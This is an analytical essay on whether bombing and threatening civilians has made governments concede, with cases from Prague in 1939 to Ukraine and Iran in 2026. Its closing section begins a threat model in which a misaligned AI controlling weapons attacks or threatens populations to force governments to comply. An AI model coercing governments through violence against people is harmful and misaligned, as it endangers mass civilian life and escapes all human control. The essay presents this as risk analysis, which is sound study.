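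Göring had good reason to make the submission look voluntary, so his account of the order of events deserves little trust. Even if he was right, the threat helped to make the Czech army obey. But the German army could have taken the country anyway, so the threat could have gained Germany at most a signature and an occupation without fighting.

Hácha also cared about the terms. He asked whether the Germans would try to turn Czechs into Germans, and told Hitler that his assurances on this were of the greatest importance to him. The assurances proved worthless, and by the summer of 1939, according to *Od obrany národních zájmů k oportunismu* (Kokoška, 2025), the occupiers were making it clear that they would not respect even the formal autonomy Hitler had decreed on 16 March. A false promise can still help an attacker if the victim believes it long enough to give in, or has nothing better to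 hope for.

### Rotterdam, May 1940

German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam early in the afternoon of 14 May 1940, on the fifth day of the invasion of the Netherlands. They killed more than 800 people and, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *Fall of Rotterdam*, left almost 80,000 homeless. At 4.50 p.m. the Dutch commander, General Henri Winkelman, ordered his forces to lay down their arms.

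Pape treats this as a success for denial. Postma (2019), a Dutch air force officer, disputes this in *Spare Them the Fate of Warsaw!*. The Dutch had withdrawn into "Fortress Holland", the region of large western cities behind rivers and flooded land, where they hoped to hold out until Allied help arrived. That morning they still held the north bank of the river in Rotterdam. They had also surrounded the German airborne troops sent to capture the queen and the government. Postma calls the position critical but not hopeless, and Winkelman told Rotterdam's commander, Colonel Pieter Scharroo, to defend the city to the last man.

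A German messenger had brought Scharroo an unsigned ultimatum at about 10.30 a.m., and Scharroo asked for a signed one. The second version gave him until 4.20 p.m., but the bombers were already on their way. The German general at Rotterdam tried to postpone the raid by radio, but his message never reached the bombers. His troops fired red flares, which turned back most of one formation. The other aircraft dropped 97 tons of bombs. Scharroo surrendered the city at 3.50 p.m. He later testified that his main reason was the German threat to do the same to Amsterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and Haarlem.

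Winkelman could still have fallen back towards The Hague. But the Germans had also given Utrecht two hours to surrender, and had dropped 4,000 leaflets threatening the city with the fate of Warsaw. Before leaving for London, the Dutch government had instructed him to keep fighting but avoid unnecessary losses. After consulting his senior commanders, he decided that losing more cities would be unnecessary.

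Historians disagree about what the Germans intended. The Anne Frank House says Göring meant to force a surrender through terror. The attempt to postpone the raid suggests that the local general mainly wanted to get his troops through the city. But Göring ordered another raid for that evening unless those troops broke through. Winkelman's beliefs matter more than Göring's aims in judging whether the bombing coerced the Dutch, and Winkelman plainly expected the Germans to destroy more cities.

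The timing makes this the best evidence in the five cases that an attack on civilians changed a commander's decision. But Postma also writes that Winkelman's remaining military options could only have delayed an inevitable defeat. In his order to the army, which Osprey Publishing prints, Winkelman explained that he wanted to spare the civilian population and that the enemy's superior weapons had broken Dutch resistance. The bombing therefore probably brought the Dutch defeat forward by days. Those days were valuable to Germany, which needed the troops for its attack on France.

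The bombing of Rotterdam did not make the Dutch government surrender. The queen and her ministers carried on the war from London, out of the Germans' reach, while the general who surrendered was still in the country with the people under threat. On the government's authority, the province of Zeeland stayed out of the surrender, and its defenders were still fighting when the Germans bombed the town of Middelburg on 17 May, according to Joods Monument, a Dutch memorial website.

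### Hanoi and Haiphong, December 1972

American B-52 bombers attacked Hanoi and the port of Haiphong for eleven days from 18 December 1972, with a pause at Christmas. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement within six weeks, but the two sides had already drafted most of it in October. President Nixon's supporters have nonetheless seen the signing as proof that heavy bombing earlier in the war would have won it.

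Under the October draft, American forces would leave Vietnam and Hanoi would return its American prisoners. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, would stay in office, but North Vietnamese troops could stay in the South. Thieu rejected the draft and asked for 69 changes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, presented these at the talks in Paris. The North Vietnamese responded by reopening points of their own, and the talks broke down on 13 December.

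The B-52s dropped about 15,000 tons of bombs, mostly on railway yards, depots, power stations and airfields. Planners did not target housing, but bombs wrecked a crowded street and a large hospital in Hanoi. The North Vietnamese counted more than 1,600 dead in the two cities, which many people had already left. North Vietnam's air defences shot down 15 B-52s. On 26 December North Vietnam agreed to resume talks, and three days later Nixon stopped the raids on the area around the two cities. The parties signed the agreement on 27 January 1973.

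The final terms differed little from the October draft, and Kissinger's aide John Negroponte reportedly joked that the Americans had bombed Hanoi into accepting American concessions. The terms included more on respecting the demarcation line between North and South, and they dropped a phrase that Thieu feared would turn a planned council of reconciliation into a coalition government. Hanoi had provisionally accepted some of these changes before the bombing. The agreement still did not require North Vietnamese troops to leave the South, which was the issue that mattered most to Thieu.

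Thieu gave up more than Hanoi did between December and January. The raids were partly meant to convince him that Nixon would use force again if the North broke the agreement, and Nixon then told him that the United States would sign without him if necessary. The bombing may therefore have done as much to get Thieu to accept the agreement as to coerce Hanoi.

The bombing probably brought Hanoi back to negotiations sooner, but Hanoi had strong reasons to return anyway. The agreement would remove American forces while leaving North Vietnam's army in place. Hanoi's offensive that spring had stalled, partly because of American air attacks and the mining of Haiphong harbour. Nixon was also short of time, because a Congress hostile to the war was about to meet.

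Pape compares 1972 with the failed bombing of 1965 to 1968. North Vietnam's civilians were less vulnerable in 1972, and American aircraft attacked nearly the same military targets both times, so neither factor explains the better result. He attributes it to North Vietnam's shift to attacking with tanks and artillery, which needed far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas did. The historian Mark Clodfelter reached a similar view in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), and stressed how little Nixon was asking for by 1972. This explanation fits the October draft well but fits December less well, because the main offensive was over and the raids were aimed at targets around the North's two biggest cities. Fear of further destruction there may have had some effect, although it produced only small changes to the text.

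### Iranian cities, 1988

Iraq fired nearly 200 missiles at Iranian cities between the end of February and 20 April 1988, in the eighth year of the Iran-Iraq War. Most of them hit Tehran. The missiles killed about 2,000 people, and more than a million are thought to have fled the capital. Iraq had bombed Iranian cities before, but its earlier missiles could not reach Tehran from Iraqi territory. In March, Iraq had also killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with poison gas at Halabja, so people in Tehran feared that the next missiles would carry chemical warheads.

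Iraq wanted Iran to accept Security Council Resolution 598, which called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal to the international border. Iran had refused since July 1987 because Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, its supreme leader, wanted the world to name Iraq as the aggressor and still hoped to bring down Saddam Hussein. Khomeini accepted the resolution in July 1988 and compared the decision to drinking poison.

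By then the missile attacks had been over for nearly three months, and Iran had suffered a series of military defeats. Iraqi forces retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days in April. They recovered the area east of Basra in May and the Majnoon oilfields in June, using chemical weapons and far more tanks and artillery than Iran could field. The US Navy sank or crippled several Iranian vessels in one day in April. On 3 July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and some Iranian leaders took this as a sign that the United States was entering the war.

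The best evidence of Khomeini's reasons is a letter he wrote to senior officials that July, which the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani released in 2006. Khomeini cited a report from the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who expected no victory for five years and asked for thousands more tanks and guns and hundreds of aircraft. The government had said it could not pay for them. Rafsanjani had commanded the war effort and favoured ending it, so he had an interest in publishing a letter that blamed the decision on the generals' demands. But the letter dates from the time of the decision, and its reasoning is mostly about military failure.

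Some historians still think the missiles were a major reason Iran gave in, because they damaged morale and made it harder to find volunteers for the front. That is plausible, and if volunteers stayed away, the attacks on cities weakened the army as well as frightening civilians. But the missiles had stopped three months before Iran gave in, which counts against the idea that it did so to end them. Fear that they would start again, perhaps with gas, could still have influenced Khomeini, but Iran's defeats explain the timing better.

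### Serbia, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, for 78 days from 24 March 1999. It wanted President Slobodan Milošević to stop his forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in the Serbian province of Kosovo and admit an international force. On 3 June he accepted terms that required nearly all Serbian forces to leave Kosovo. NATO had not fought a ground battle, and the British military historian John Keegan wrote within days that the outcome proved air power alone could win a war.

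The raids first targeted air defences and troops, then spread to bridges, factories, oil refineries, government buildings and the electricity supply. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths, a small number compared with the Second World War, so the civilian suffering that might have moved Milošević came mainly from damage to the economy and daily life.

Historians and analysts have explained his decision in several ways.

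- **Damage to the economy.** Stephen Hosmer, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2001 that Milošević gave in mainly because he expected much heavier bombing if he refused. Many of his political allies owned or managed businesses that NATO was hitting or could hit next.
- **The threat of invasion.** Late in May NATO approved a force of up to 50,000 soldiers near Kosovo, officially for peacekeeping, and American and British leaders were talking more openly about a ground war. But they had not agreed to fight one, and preparing an invasion would have taken months.
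- **The loss of Russian support.** Moscow had opposed the bombing from the start. On 2 June its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, came to Belgrade with the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, to present terms that Russia and the West had agreed on. Milošević could no longer expect Russia to get him a better offer.
- **Softer terms.** Before the war, at Rambouillet in France, Western governments had demanded that NATO troops be free to move throughout Yugoslavia, and that an international meeting consider Kosovo's final status after three years. The June terms confined the troops to Kosovo, put the province under the United Nations and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity.

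The last explanation is only partly right, because the new terms were harsher than the Rambouillet proposal in one respect. At Rambouillet, Western governments were willing to let several thousand Serbian police and border troops stay in Kosovo for a time. Still, Milošević could present a United Nations mandate with Russian participation as better than surrender to NATO.

These explanations also reinforce one another. Russia's change of position left Milošević facing more bombing without a powerful backer, and weeks of damage to roads and bridges would have made an invasion more frightening. There was also some unrest in May, when families of reservists from towns in southern Serbia protested to bring their men home from Kosovo and some soldiers deserted. The protests were a response to the fighting as well as the bombing.

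The 1999 Kosovo war comes closest to a success for air attack without defeat on the ground, since most of the Serbian army survived and withdrew from Kosovo. It is weaker evidence for punishing civilians, because nobody can separate the effect of public hardship from the effects of the losses suffered by Milošević's allies, the fear of invasion and the loss of Russian support. Conceding also left Milošević in power. He fell in October 2000, after trying to deny that he had lost an election.

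### The conditions that recur

| Case | What the leaders gave up | Military position | Assurance | Who could yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, 1939 | Independence | Hopeless | Hitler's promise of autonomy, soon broken | A president whose army obeyed |
| Rotterdam, 1940 | The army's resistance, except in Zeeland | Losing, with days of fighting left | An ultimatum that offered to spare Utrecht | A general with full powers |
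| Hanoi, 1972 | Small changes to a draft it had accepted | Offensive stalled, but troops still in the South | An agreement that took American forces home | The Communist Party leadership |
| Iran, 1988 | Its demand that Iraq be named the aggressor, and the hope of toppling Saddam Hussein | In retreat | A United Nations ceasefire | Khomeini |
| Serbia, 1999 | Control of Kosovo | Army largely intact, invasion possible | Terms backed by Russia and the United Nations | Milošević |

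Attackers made limited demands in three of the five cases. North Vietnam, Iran and Serbia kept their governments and most or all of their own territory. Germany demanded far more from the Czechs and the Dutch, but it had armies ready to take it. In these cases, attackers won large concessions only when the defender was about to lose anyway, and had to settle for less when the defender could fight on. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but this fits Pape's argument that governments rarely give up territory they can still defend.

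All the targets had a poor prospect of getting what they wanted by continuing to fight, though not all of them faced imminent defeat. Hanoi could not drive out the Americans by force that winter, Iran could not reach Baghdad, and Milošević could not hit back effectively at NATO's aircraft.

All five targets also had some reason to expect that the attacks would stop, and someone with enough authority to accept the terms. But most wartime governments have a leader who could order a halt, including many that fought on under heavy bombing. And because all five cases ended in concessions, we cannot tell from them how often the same conditions failed to produce any. At best, they show what made it easier for these leaders to stop.

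None of the five cases shows that harm to civilians was enough by itself to win concessions. Serbia comes closest in that it conceded without a ground war, and Rotterdam in that the decision to surrender followed so soon after the attack. But Milošević was also losing Russian support, and Winkelman's forces were already being defeated on the ground.

### Punishment as an addition

Sceptics have shown that punishment seldom works alone, but defenders of city bombing need only claim that it can add to military pressure and change a decision that neither would have changed separately. Pape's own formula allows for this. The government in the earlier example values what it is fighting for at 100, has a 0.4 chance of keeping it and expects losses of 27. If military setbacks cut its chance to 0.3, resisting is still worth 30 − 27 = 3. If bombing raises its expected losses to 36, resisting is worth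 40 − 36 = 4. In either case it fights on. If both happen, resisting is worth 30 − 36 = −6, and it gives in.

Winkelman's decision seems to fit this pattern. He had not surrendered by the morning of 14 May, after four days of defeats, but the threat to more cities made him surrender by the afternoon. Byman and Waxman made a similar argument about Kosovo. Even Overy, who writes that bombing in Europe was never a war-winning strategy, describes it as one part of a broader strategic picture, which is consistent with it having contributed.

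The argument is sound, but it does not show how much attackers usually gain from punishment. Pape's few relevant cases showed no gain, and the gain was modest in most of the episodes here. Surrender came some days earlier in the Netherlands, and the attacker won a few clauses of the peace agreement in Vietnam. Serbia is the only one of these episodes in which bombing might have saved the attacker from a long ground campaign.

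Defenders of punishment can also reply that the sceptics have studied the wrong cases, because when a threat works at once, no bombing campaign follows for them to count. Gurantz (2022) makes this argument in *Does Punishment Work?* and wants research on conventional bombing to follow the study of nuclear deterrence, which examines how threats affect diplomacy even when nobody carries them out. He also notes that the political scientist Karl Mueller objects to Pape's focus on disputes over vital interests, on the grounds that the United States usually uses coercive air power when its own stakes are not vital.

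Prague partly supports Gurantz. It is not among the four disputes in Pape's list in which the attacker only made threats, so adding it would improve the record of threats against cities. But Hácha also had German divisions on his border and almost no army to stop them. Gurantz also cites an older example from John Warden, the air force colonel who criticised Pape. Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 while the Allied blockade was still in force, but it had already lost the war and given up much of its heavy weaponry, so it too had little means to resist.

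## Do precise strikes on power grids and leaders compel more than burning cities?

Much of the case against punishment comes from campaigns in which bomber crews could seldom hit anything smaller than a city. Accurate weapons might change the result, because an attacker can now cut off a country's electricity, and with it heating, water pumps and trains, without burning houses, or kill its rulers while leaving most of the population alone. Hy Rothstein (2026), in the Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?*, writes that coercion offers the benefits of winning a war without the losses. He adds that air power has arguably made coercion more attractive, especially to wealthy democracies that worry about casualties.

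By Schelling's reasoning, accuracy has another advantage. An attacker who can hit one power station and spare the next can show his power while holding the rest hostage. But accuracy also reduces the harm. A family that loses electricity for an evening has lost much less than one whose home has burned down, and it can expect the lights to come back on. Killing rulers creates a different problem, because someone has to accept the attacker's demands and make the army obey.

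### Baghdad in 1991

The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait tried both methods at once. Its plan for the first 24 hours listed more than 150 targets. According to From Balloons to Drones' *#DesertStorm30*, that was more than the Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in wartime Britain, hit in all of 1942 and 1943. Aircraft and missiles struck over 50 of the targets, including leadership sites, headquarters and army units, within 90 minutes. The planners hoped that hitting so many targets at once would paralyse the government.

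Baghdad lost its electricity almost immediately. The US Air Force's survey of the war found that attacks had damaged, destroyed or cut off nearly 88 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity. Saddam Hussein survived, kept control of his army and did not withdraw from Kuwait. On 13 February an accurate strike on the Al Firdos bunker killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside, and Washington sharply restricted attacks on central Baghdad for the rest of the war.

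Shortly before the ground offensive, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal, with conditions that the coalition rejected. Pape credits this offer to the bombing of the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait rather than the raids on Baghdad. He argues more generally that precise weapons coerce best in "theater air attacks" on forces in the field. The offer came after five weeks of attacks on both the army and the capital, so we can't tell from the timing which attacks prompted it. But the blackout began on the first night, and Saddam endured it for more than a month.

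Most of the harm from the blackout probably came after the fighting. Without power, Iraq could not pump and treat enough water or sewage. The American demographer Beth Daponte estimated that about 3,500 civilians died from the direct effects of the war, and about 111,000 from its later effects on health. Sanctions and the civil war that followed make the second figure uncertain. If it is roughly right, attacking a power system can kill many people and still put little pressure on a government, because most of them die too late to affect its decision.

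Iraqis did revolt in March 1991, after their army's defeat, but Saddam's remaining troops crushed the uprising. He stayed in power until an American-led army invaded in 2003.

### Ukraine's power system

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power system is a much better test, because it has gone on for four years and pollsters have surveyed Ukrainians throughout. The systematic attacks began on 10 October 2022. On 23 November, missiles forced every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control off the grid and left most of the country without power for a time. By the end of the first winter, according to the International Energy Agency, Russia had occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity and damaged about half of its large substations.

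A second campaign started on 22 March 2024 and concentrated on power stations, which take longer to repair than substations. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that by June Ukraine had lost 9 gigawatts of capacity, about half of what it had needed at the previous winter's peak. In September, United Nations monitors expected power cuts of 4 to 18 hours a day in the coming winter. The Cipher Brief's *Russia is Targeting Civilians in Ukraine* reports that during the winter of 2025–26 the mayor of Kyiv said his city of 3.6 million people had only about half the electricity it needed.

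The United Nations had counted 14,383 civilians killed in Ukraine by late 2025, including 673 children. This total covers every kind of attack, including the shelling near the front that caused many of the deaths. Strikes on the power system killed far fewer people directly. UN monitors attributed just over a hundred deaths to the first few months of strikes on infrastructure. These strikes were mild punishment compared with the bombing of Tokyo or Hamburg, though the cold and dark affected millions.

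The most direct poll was taken on 21–23 October 2022, less than two weeks after the campaign began. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked people whether Ukraine should continue armed resistance even if Russia kept shelling its cities, or negotiate to stop the shelling as soon as possible even if that meant concessions. Eighty-six per cent wanted to continue and 10 per cent to negotiate.

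KIIS has also repeatedly offered people two statements about territory. One is that Ukraine should under no circumstances give up any territory, even if the war lasts longer and its independence is in danger. The other is that Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace as soon as possible and preserve its independence.

| Date of poll | Strikes on the power system | Give up no territory | May give up some |
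|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Campaign not begun | 82% | 10% |
| September 2022 | Campaign not begun | 87% | 8% |
| December 2022 | Heavy | 85% | 8% |
| May 2023 | Much reduced | 84% | 10% |
| December 2023 | Lighter than a year earlier | 74% | 19% |
| February 2024 | Lighter than a year earlier | 65% | 26% |
| May 2024 | Heavy | 55% | 32% |
| October 2024 | Heavy until the end of August | 58% | 32% |
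| December 2024 | Heavy | 51% | 38% |
| May–June 2025 | Reduced | 52% | 38% |

Ukrainian opinion hardly changed during the first winter of blackouts. The share of Ukrainians refusing any concession fell by 19 percentage points between May 2023 and February 2024, a period of lighter strikes. In those months Ukraine's counteroffensive failed and the American Congress held up military aid. The timing suggests that war weariness and doubt about winning explain the fall better than the loss of electricity does.

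The strikes may still have contributed later. Refusal fell by another 10 points between February and May 2024, as the second campaign began, and by 7 points between October and December that year, when Russia was again attacking the grid. But it rose slightly after a summer of long power cuts. The falls also coincided with bad news from the front and talk of a settlement under Donald Trump, who won the American election in November. National polls cannot separate these causes. Comparing districts that lost power for different lengths of time would do more to separate them, if the comparison also accounted for how near each district was to the fighting. KIIS did not poll people in occupied areas or those who had fled abroad, so its figures leave out many of the people the war has hurt most.

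Many Ukrainians who want the war to end still reject Russia's terms. In Gallup polls, the share who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in July 2025, when 69 per cent wanted to negotiate an end as soon as possible. Yet in the KIIS poll of May and June 2025, 78 per cent opposed handing over territory that Ukraine still controlled. In January 2026, after months of severe attacks on the grid, KIIS asked about giving up the whole of the Donbas, the eastern region Russia demands, in exchange for American and European security guarantees. Just over half rejected this, and about four in ten said they would accept it. The offer of guarantees may explain the difference between the two KIIS results as much as another winter of bombing does, since many Ukrainians expect Russia to attack again after any settlement.

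The bombardment continued through the autumn of 2026. In early November, ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* reported that someone in the United States had slowed the satellite network that guided Ukraine's interceptor drones, which contributed to more civilian casualties in Kyiv. In *Bear Traps and Dropped Bridges* (2026), Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, describes one of the heaviest Russian bombardments of the war, which came later that month. Russian ballistic missiles were still destroying substations in the last week of November, he reports in *Merkury Smashed, Record High Russian Casualties and that Kushner Interview* (2026).

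Ukraine was fighting back more effectively than two years earlier. Its forces said they had defeated a planned Russian encirclement in the Kharkiv region, and they brought down the road deck of the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. Its General Staff claimed nearly 63,000 Russian casualties in November, a record if the figure is right. The government was negotiating and wanted written security guarantees, but it had not accepted Moscow's terms.

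Pape's theory would predict this refusal, because Ukraine's military plan still looked workable. The refusal is weaker evidence about what blackouts would do to a country whose army was collapsing. Russia may also have had other reasons for its strikes, such as slowing arms production and drawing air defences away from the front, and the strikes could have done both without changing opinion in Kyiv.

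### Forty days over Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israeli aircraft killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and dozens of other senior officials. The French research institute Ifri, in *Fury from the Skies* (2026), counts nearly 19,000 sorties against about 24,000 targets over 40 days, without major ground fighting. It calls the campaign the first full-scale test since 1945 of the claim that air power alone can topple a major regional regime.

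Most of the targets were air defences, missile and drone sites, ships, command posts and leaders. The campaign was therefore mainly denial and decapitation, and its failure to make Iran submit does not directly test whether punishing civilians works. Some of the bombing, such as destroying a nuclear plant, was instead brute force in Schelling's sense.

The aims also kept changing. In early March President Trump said he would accept only "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER". He urged Iranians to overthrow their government, but also hinted that he could accept a more cooperative leader from within it, according to CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, told CBS News that no reasonable person in Israel's government or military still thought regime change was feasible.

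| Declared aim | Ifri's verdict |
|---|---|
| Change of regime | Failed |
| End the nuclear programme | Partly achieved, with 440 kg of highly enriched uranium still hidden |
| Destroy ballistic missile capabilities | Partly achieved |
| Destroy the navy | Largely achieved |
| Break up the network of allied militias | Failed |

Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at American bases and Gulf states, and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. Reopening the strait then became another American aim. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), the analysts Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco argue that the United States succeeded in destroying targets from high above Iran but failed to stop the disruption low over the sea, where drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars made the strait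 too dangerous for commercial ships. American aircraft could hit targets all over Iran, but the threat to their bases had pushed many of them too far back to guard a 21-mile-wide strait.

This is a problem for denial as well as for punishment. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, points out in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) that closing the strait depended less on how many weapons Iran had than on maintaining a credible threat to shipping. Even if the United States destroyed most of the launchers, the rest would still deter insurers and shipowners.

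### Killing rulers from the air

Khamenei's death was the most complete success air forces have had in killing the head of an enemy government. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Schmitt writes that Mojtaba is considered at least as hard-line as his father, and that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, may now be stronger. Pape had warned CBS News in the first week that bombing usually stirs up nationalism and produces a harsher leader. His prediction appears correct, although nobody can know what the elder Khamenei would have conceded in the same position.

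Iran had prepared for such an attack. According to Ifri, it had been building a "mosaic defense" since 2005, which spread authority so that commanders could carry on after losing their superiors. Iran withstood the first strikes and quickly rebuilt its command. Ifri thinks the attackers then drifted from trying to paralyse the government to trying to wear it down, and finally to trying to coerce it, which they had not originally planned.

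Earlier attempts on leaders had mostly missed.

| Target | Result of the attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya, 1986 | Survived | He ruled for another 25 years |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq, 1991 | Survived | A ground war freed Kuwait, and he stayed in power |
| Dzhokhar Dudayev, Chechnya, 1996 | Killed by Russian missiles | His successors retook Grozny, and Russia withdrew |
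| Saddam Hussein and his circle, Iraq, 2003 | About 50 strikes killed none of the intended leaders | A ground invasion overthrew the government |
| Gaddafi, Libya, 2011 | Aircraft hit his convoy, and rebels killed him | The rebels had already taken the capital |
| Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah, 2024 | Killed by Israeli bombs | Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months later |
| Ali Khamenei, Iran, 2026 | Killed | His son took over, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz |

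Nasrallah's death is the best evidence that killing leaders can compel an enemy. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement he led, gave up its demand that Israel stop fighting in Gaza before it would accept a ceasefire. But Israel had also killed many of its other commanders, destroyed much of its arsenal and sent troops into southern Lebanon, so Hezbollah was losing militarily as well.

Pape told CBS News that states had tried for over a century to topple regimes with air power alone, and that "it has never worked". Military Strategy Magazine considers Japan in 1945, Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011 as possible exceptions, and finds each of them ambiguous. Japan kept its emperor and much of its bureaucracy. Milošević fell more than a year after NATO stopped bombing Serbia. The Libyan rebels had an army on the ground, so air power was not used alone. These cases do not refute Pape's claim, but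 the claim is only about overthrowing governments and does not rule out winning smaller concessions by air attack.

Schmitt quotes American air force doctrine that killing a leader works best when the leader is a single charismatic ruler who is hard to replace, or heads a rigid hierarchy. The qualities that make killing a leader disruptive also make that leader useful for ending a war. Hirohito was almost impossible to replace, and his authority finally made Japan's armies lay down their weapons. According to the same doctrine, American forces have often avoided attacking an enemy's national leadership so that somebody would be left to make peace.

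Trump often cited Venezuela as his model. In January 2026 American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and an interim leader who cooperated with Washington took over. That operation used troops on the ground, and it depended on finding a successor who was willing to comply and able to govern. An air strike can remove a leader, but it gives the attacker no control over who replaces him.

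### The threat to the power stations

The war's clearest threat of punishment came in early April, when Trump set a deadline for Iran to open the strait and vowed to destroy its bridges and power plants if it refused. National Review's *No, Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure Are Not Banned Under International Law* reports that he also posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight". A ceasefire followed on 7 April, though Ifri dates it to 8 April.

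The timing suggests the threat had some effect. Iran had already lost its supreme leader and much of its navy, and a widespread attack on its power stations would have caused a kind of suffering that most Iranians had so far escaped.

But Trump had demanded an open strait, and according to Ifri it had still not reopened a month after the ceasefire, when oil cost more than 100 dollars a barrel, up from 70 before the war. In Ifri's reading, the United States and Israel implicitly lowered their ambitions by accepting the ceasefire. The threat may therefore have helped bring about a pause that both sides wanted without getting the strait reopened.

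The analysts Ginger Matchett and Joseph Webster argued at the time that attacking Iran's civilian infrastructure would be devastating for its people and ineffective for the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's summary *Matchett in AFP, France 24, and Arab News* (2026). The full attack did not come before the ceasefire, so their forecast about its effect remains untested. However, Inkstick's *From Ukraine to Iran* (2026) reports that American strikes did hit several desalination plants.

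### From the ceasefire to December

Washington added a naval blockade of Iranian ports. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending hostilities, but they were exchanging strikes again before the month ended. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reports an agreement to stop and let ships through safely. That truce had also broken down by 25 July, when Christopher McCallion published *Time To Abandon Coercion As America's Default Strategy* (2026). Trump announced more strikes on 2 August. Another truce followed that month, but Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) says the two main diplomatic efforts since February have produced only temporary pauses.

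In September, negotiators in New York explored a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). They did not finalise it. Iran then offered a two-day plan. On the first day, Washington would meet its commitments, including lifting recent sanctions, and on the second, Iran would open the strait and begin talks on a final agreement. In People's Daily Online's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi calls the situation "neither war nor peace". In the week to 18 November, shipping through the strait was still about 65 per cent below its pre-war level, according to a second-hand figure in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Пробив*.

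Late that month, Trump gave Iran until early 2027 to reach an agreement and warned that large-scale operations could resume. On 29 November, the Revolutionary Guards reported that two more oil tankers had hit mines. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes American forces escorting ships through the strait while Qatar and Pakistan carried messages between the two governments.

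On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed a peace agreement. Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, replied that the strait would stay closed until the United States had fully met seven conditions, according to *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Rezaei sounds much tougher than Araghchi, but both insist that Washington should move first.

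### Failure or leverage?

Schmitt thinks that by killing Khamenei on the first night, the attackers "expended the campaign's greatest leverage before bargaining began" and told the surviving leaders that the regime itself was at stake. After that, he argues, they could only threaten more of what Iran had already shown it could survive. He also contrasts bombing with occupation or blockade. A country under blockade loses something every day until it gives way or breaks out, whereas air strikes are separate events that it can choose to absorb.

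Others blame the way Washington used its power. An article in Small Wars Journal lists unclear and shifting demands, escalation so fast that no intermediate threats were left, damage to the command structures Iran needed to negotiate and enforce a deal, and confusion of deterrence with compellence. The policy analysis *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* concludes that the move to compellence increased the burden on Washington without making Iran comply. Eliot Cohen, an American scholar of strategy, told Mounk in *Eliot Cohen on Why America Keeps Losing Wars It Should Win* (2026) that the US government went to war without clearly explaining how its means would produce the result it wanted.

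These critics leave open whether a better campaign could have worked. An attacker that demanded only limits on uranium, spared Khamenei and threatened the power stations without striking them might have won more. Iran might also have refused that narrower demand, since it had resisted decades of sanctions and an American attack on its nuclear sites in June 2025.

Another article in Small Wars Journal defends the war, arguing that the operations were meant to change the strategic environment rather than end the conflict immediately. It says Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were nearing thresholds that other methods could not easily reverse. Iran has lost much of its navy and part of its missile force, and Ifri considers it too early to judge the campaign. But most of these gains came from physical destruction, so they provide little evidence about coercion. The modest aim the article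 describes is also hard to reconcile with a public demand for unconditional surrender.

The case for lasting leverage is more convincing when it rests on the blockade. Since September, Iran has proposed opening the strait in return for relief from economic pressure, so the United States does have something to trade. But it would be trading for a waterway that was open before the war began. Iran has leverage too, because the price of oil puts pressure on American voters and allies much as the blockade does on Iran.

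Bremer and Grieco explain Iran's success by saying that people tolerate sudden devastation better than a chronic, growing inconvenience. Ukraine is a strong counterexample, because its people have lived with chronic power cuts for four years without conceding. The stakes seem to matter more than the type of harm. Iran's rulers were fighting for survival and Ukrainians for their country, while Americans were paying more for petrol in a war their government could leave. Ralph Peters, in *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), warns that generalisations about such attacks are at least as likely to mislead as to enlighten. That applies here because both wars were unfinished in December 2026, and Iran's power stations had mostly been threatened rather than struck. But Kyiv and Tehran had not yet accepted their attackers'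 main demands, despite the accuracy of the weapons and the choice of targets.

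## Would an AI's strikes on populations make governments capitulate?

Suppose a misaligned AI already controls weapons that can kill large numbers of people. It attacks a population, or threatens to, and tells governments what they must do to make it stop. No AI has done this, so nobody can count successes and failures as Pape did for air campaigns. Any answer has to rest on an analogy with states that have bombed cities. This is weak evidence, because an AI could differ from every past attacker in ways that matter more than the similarities.

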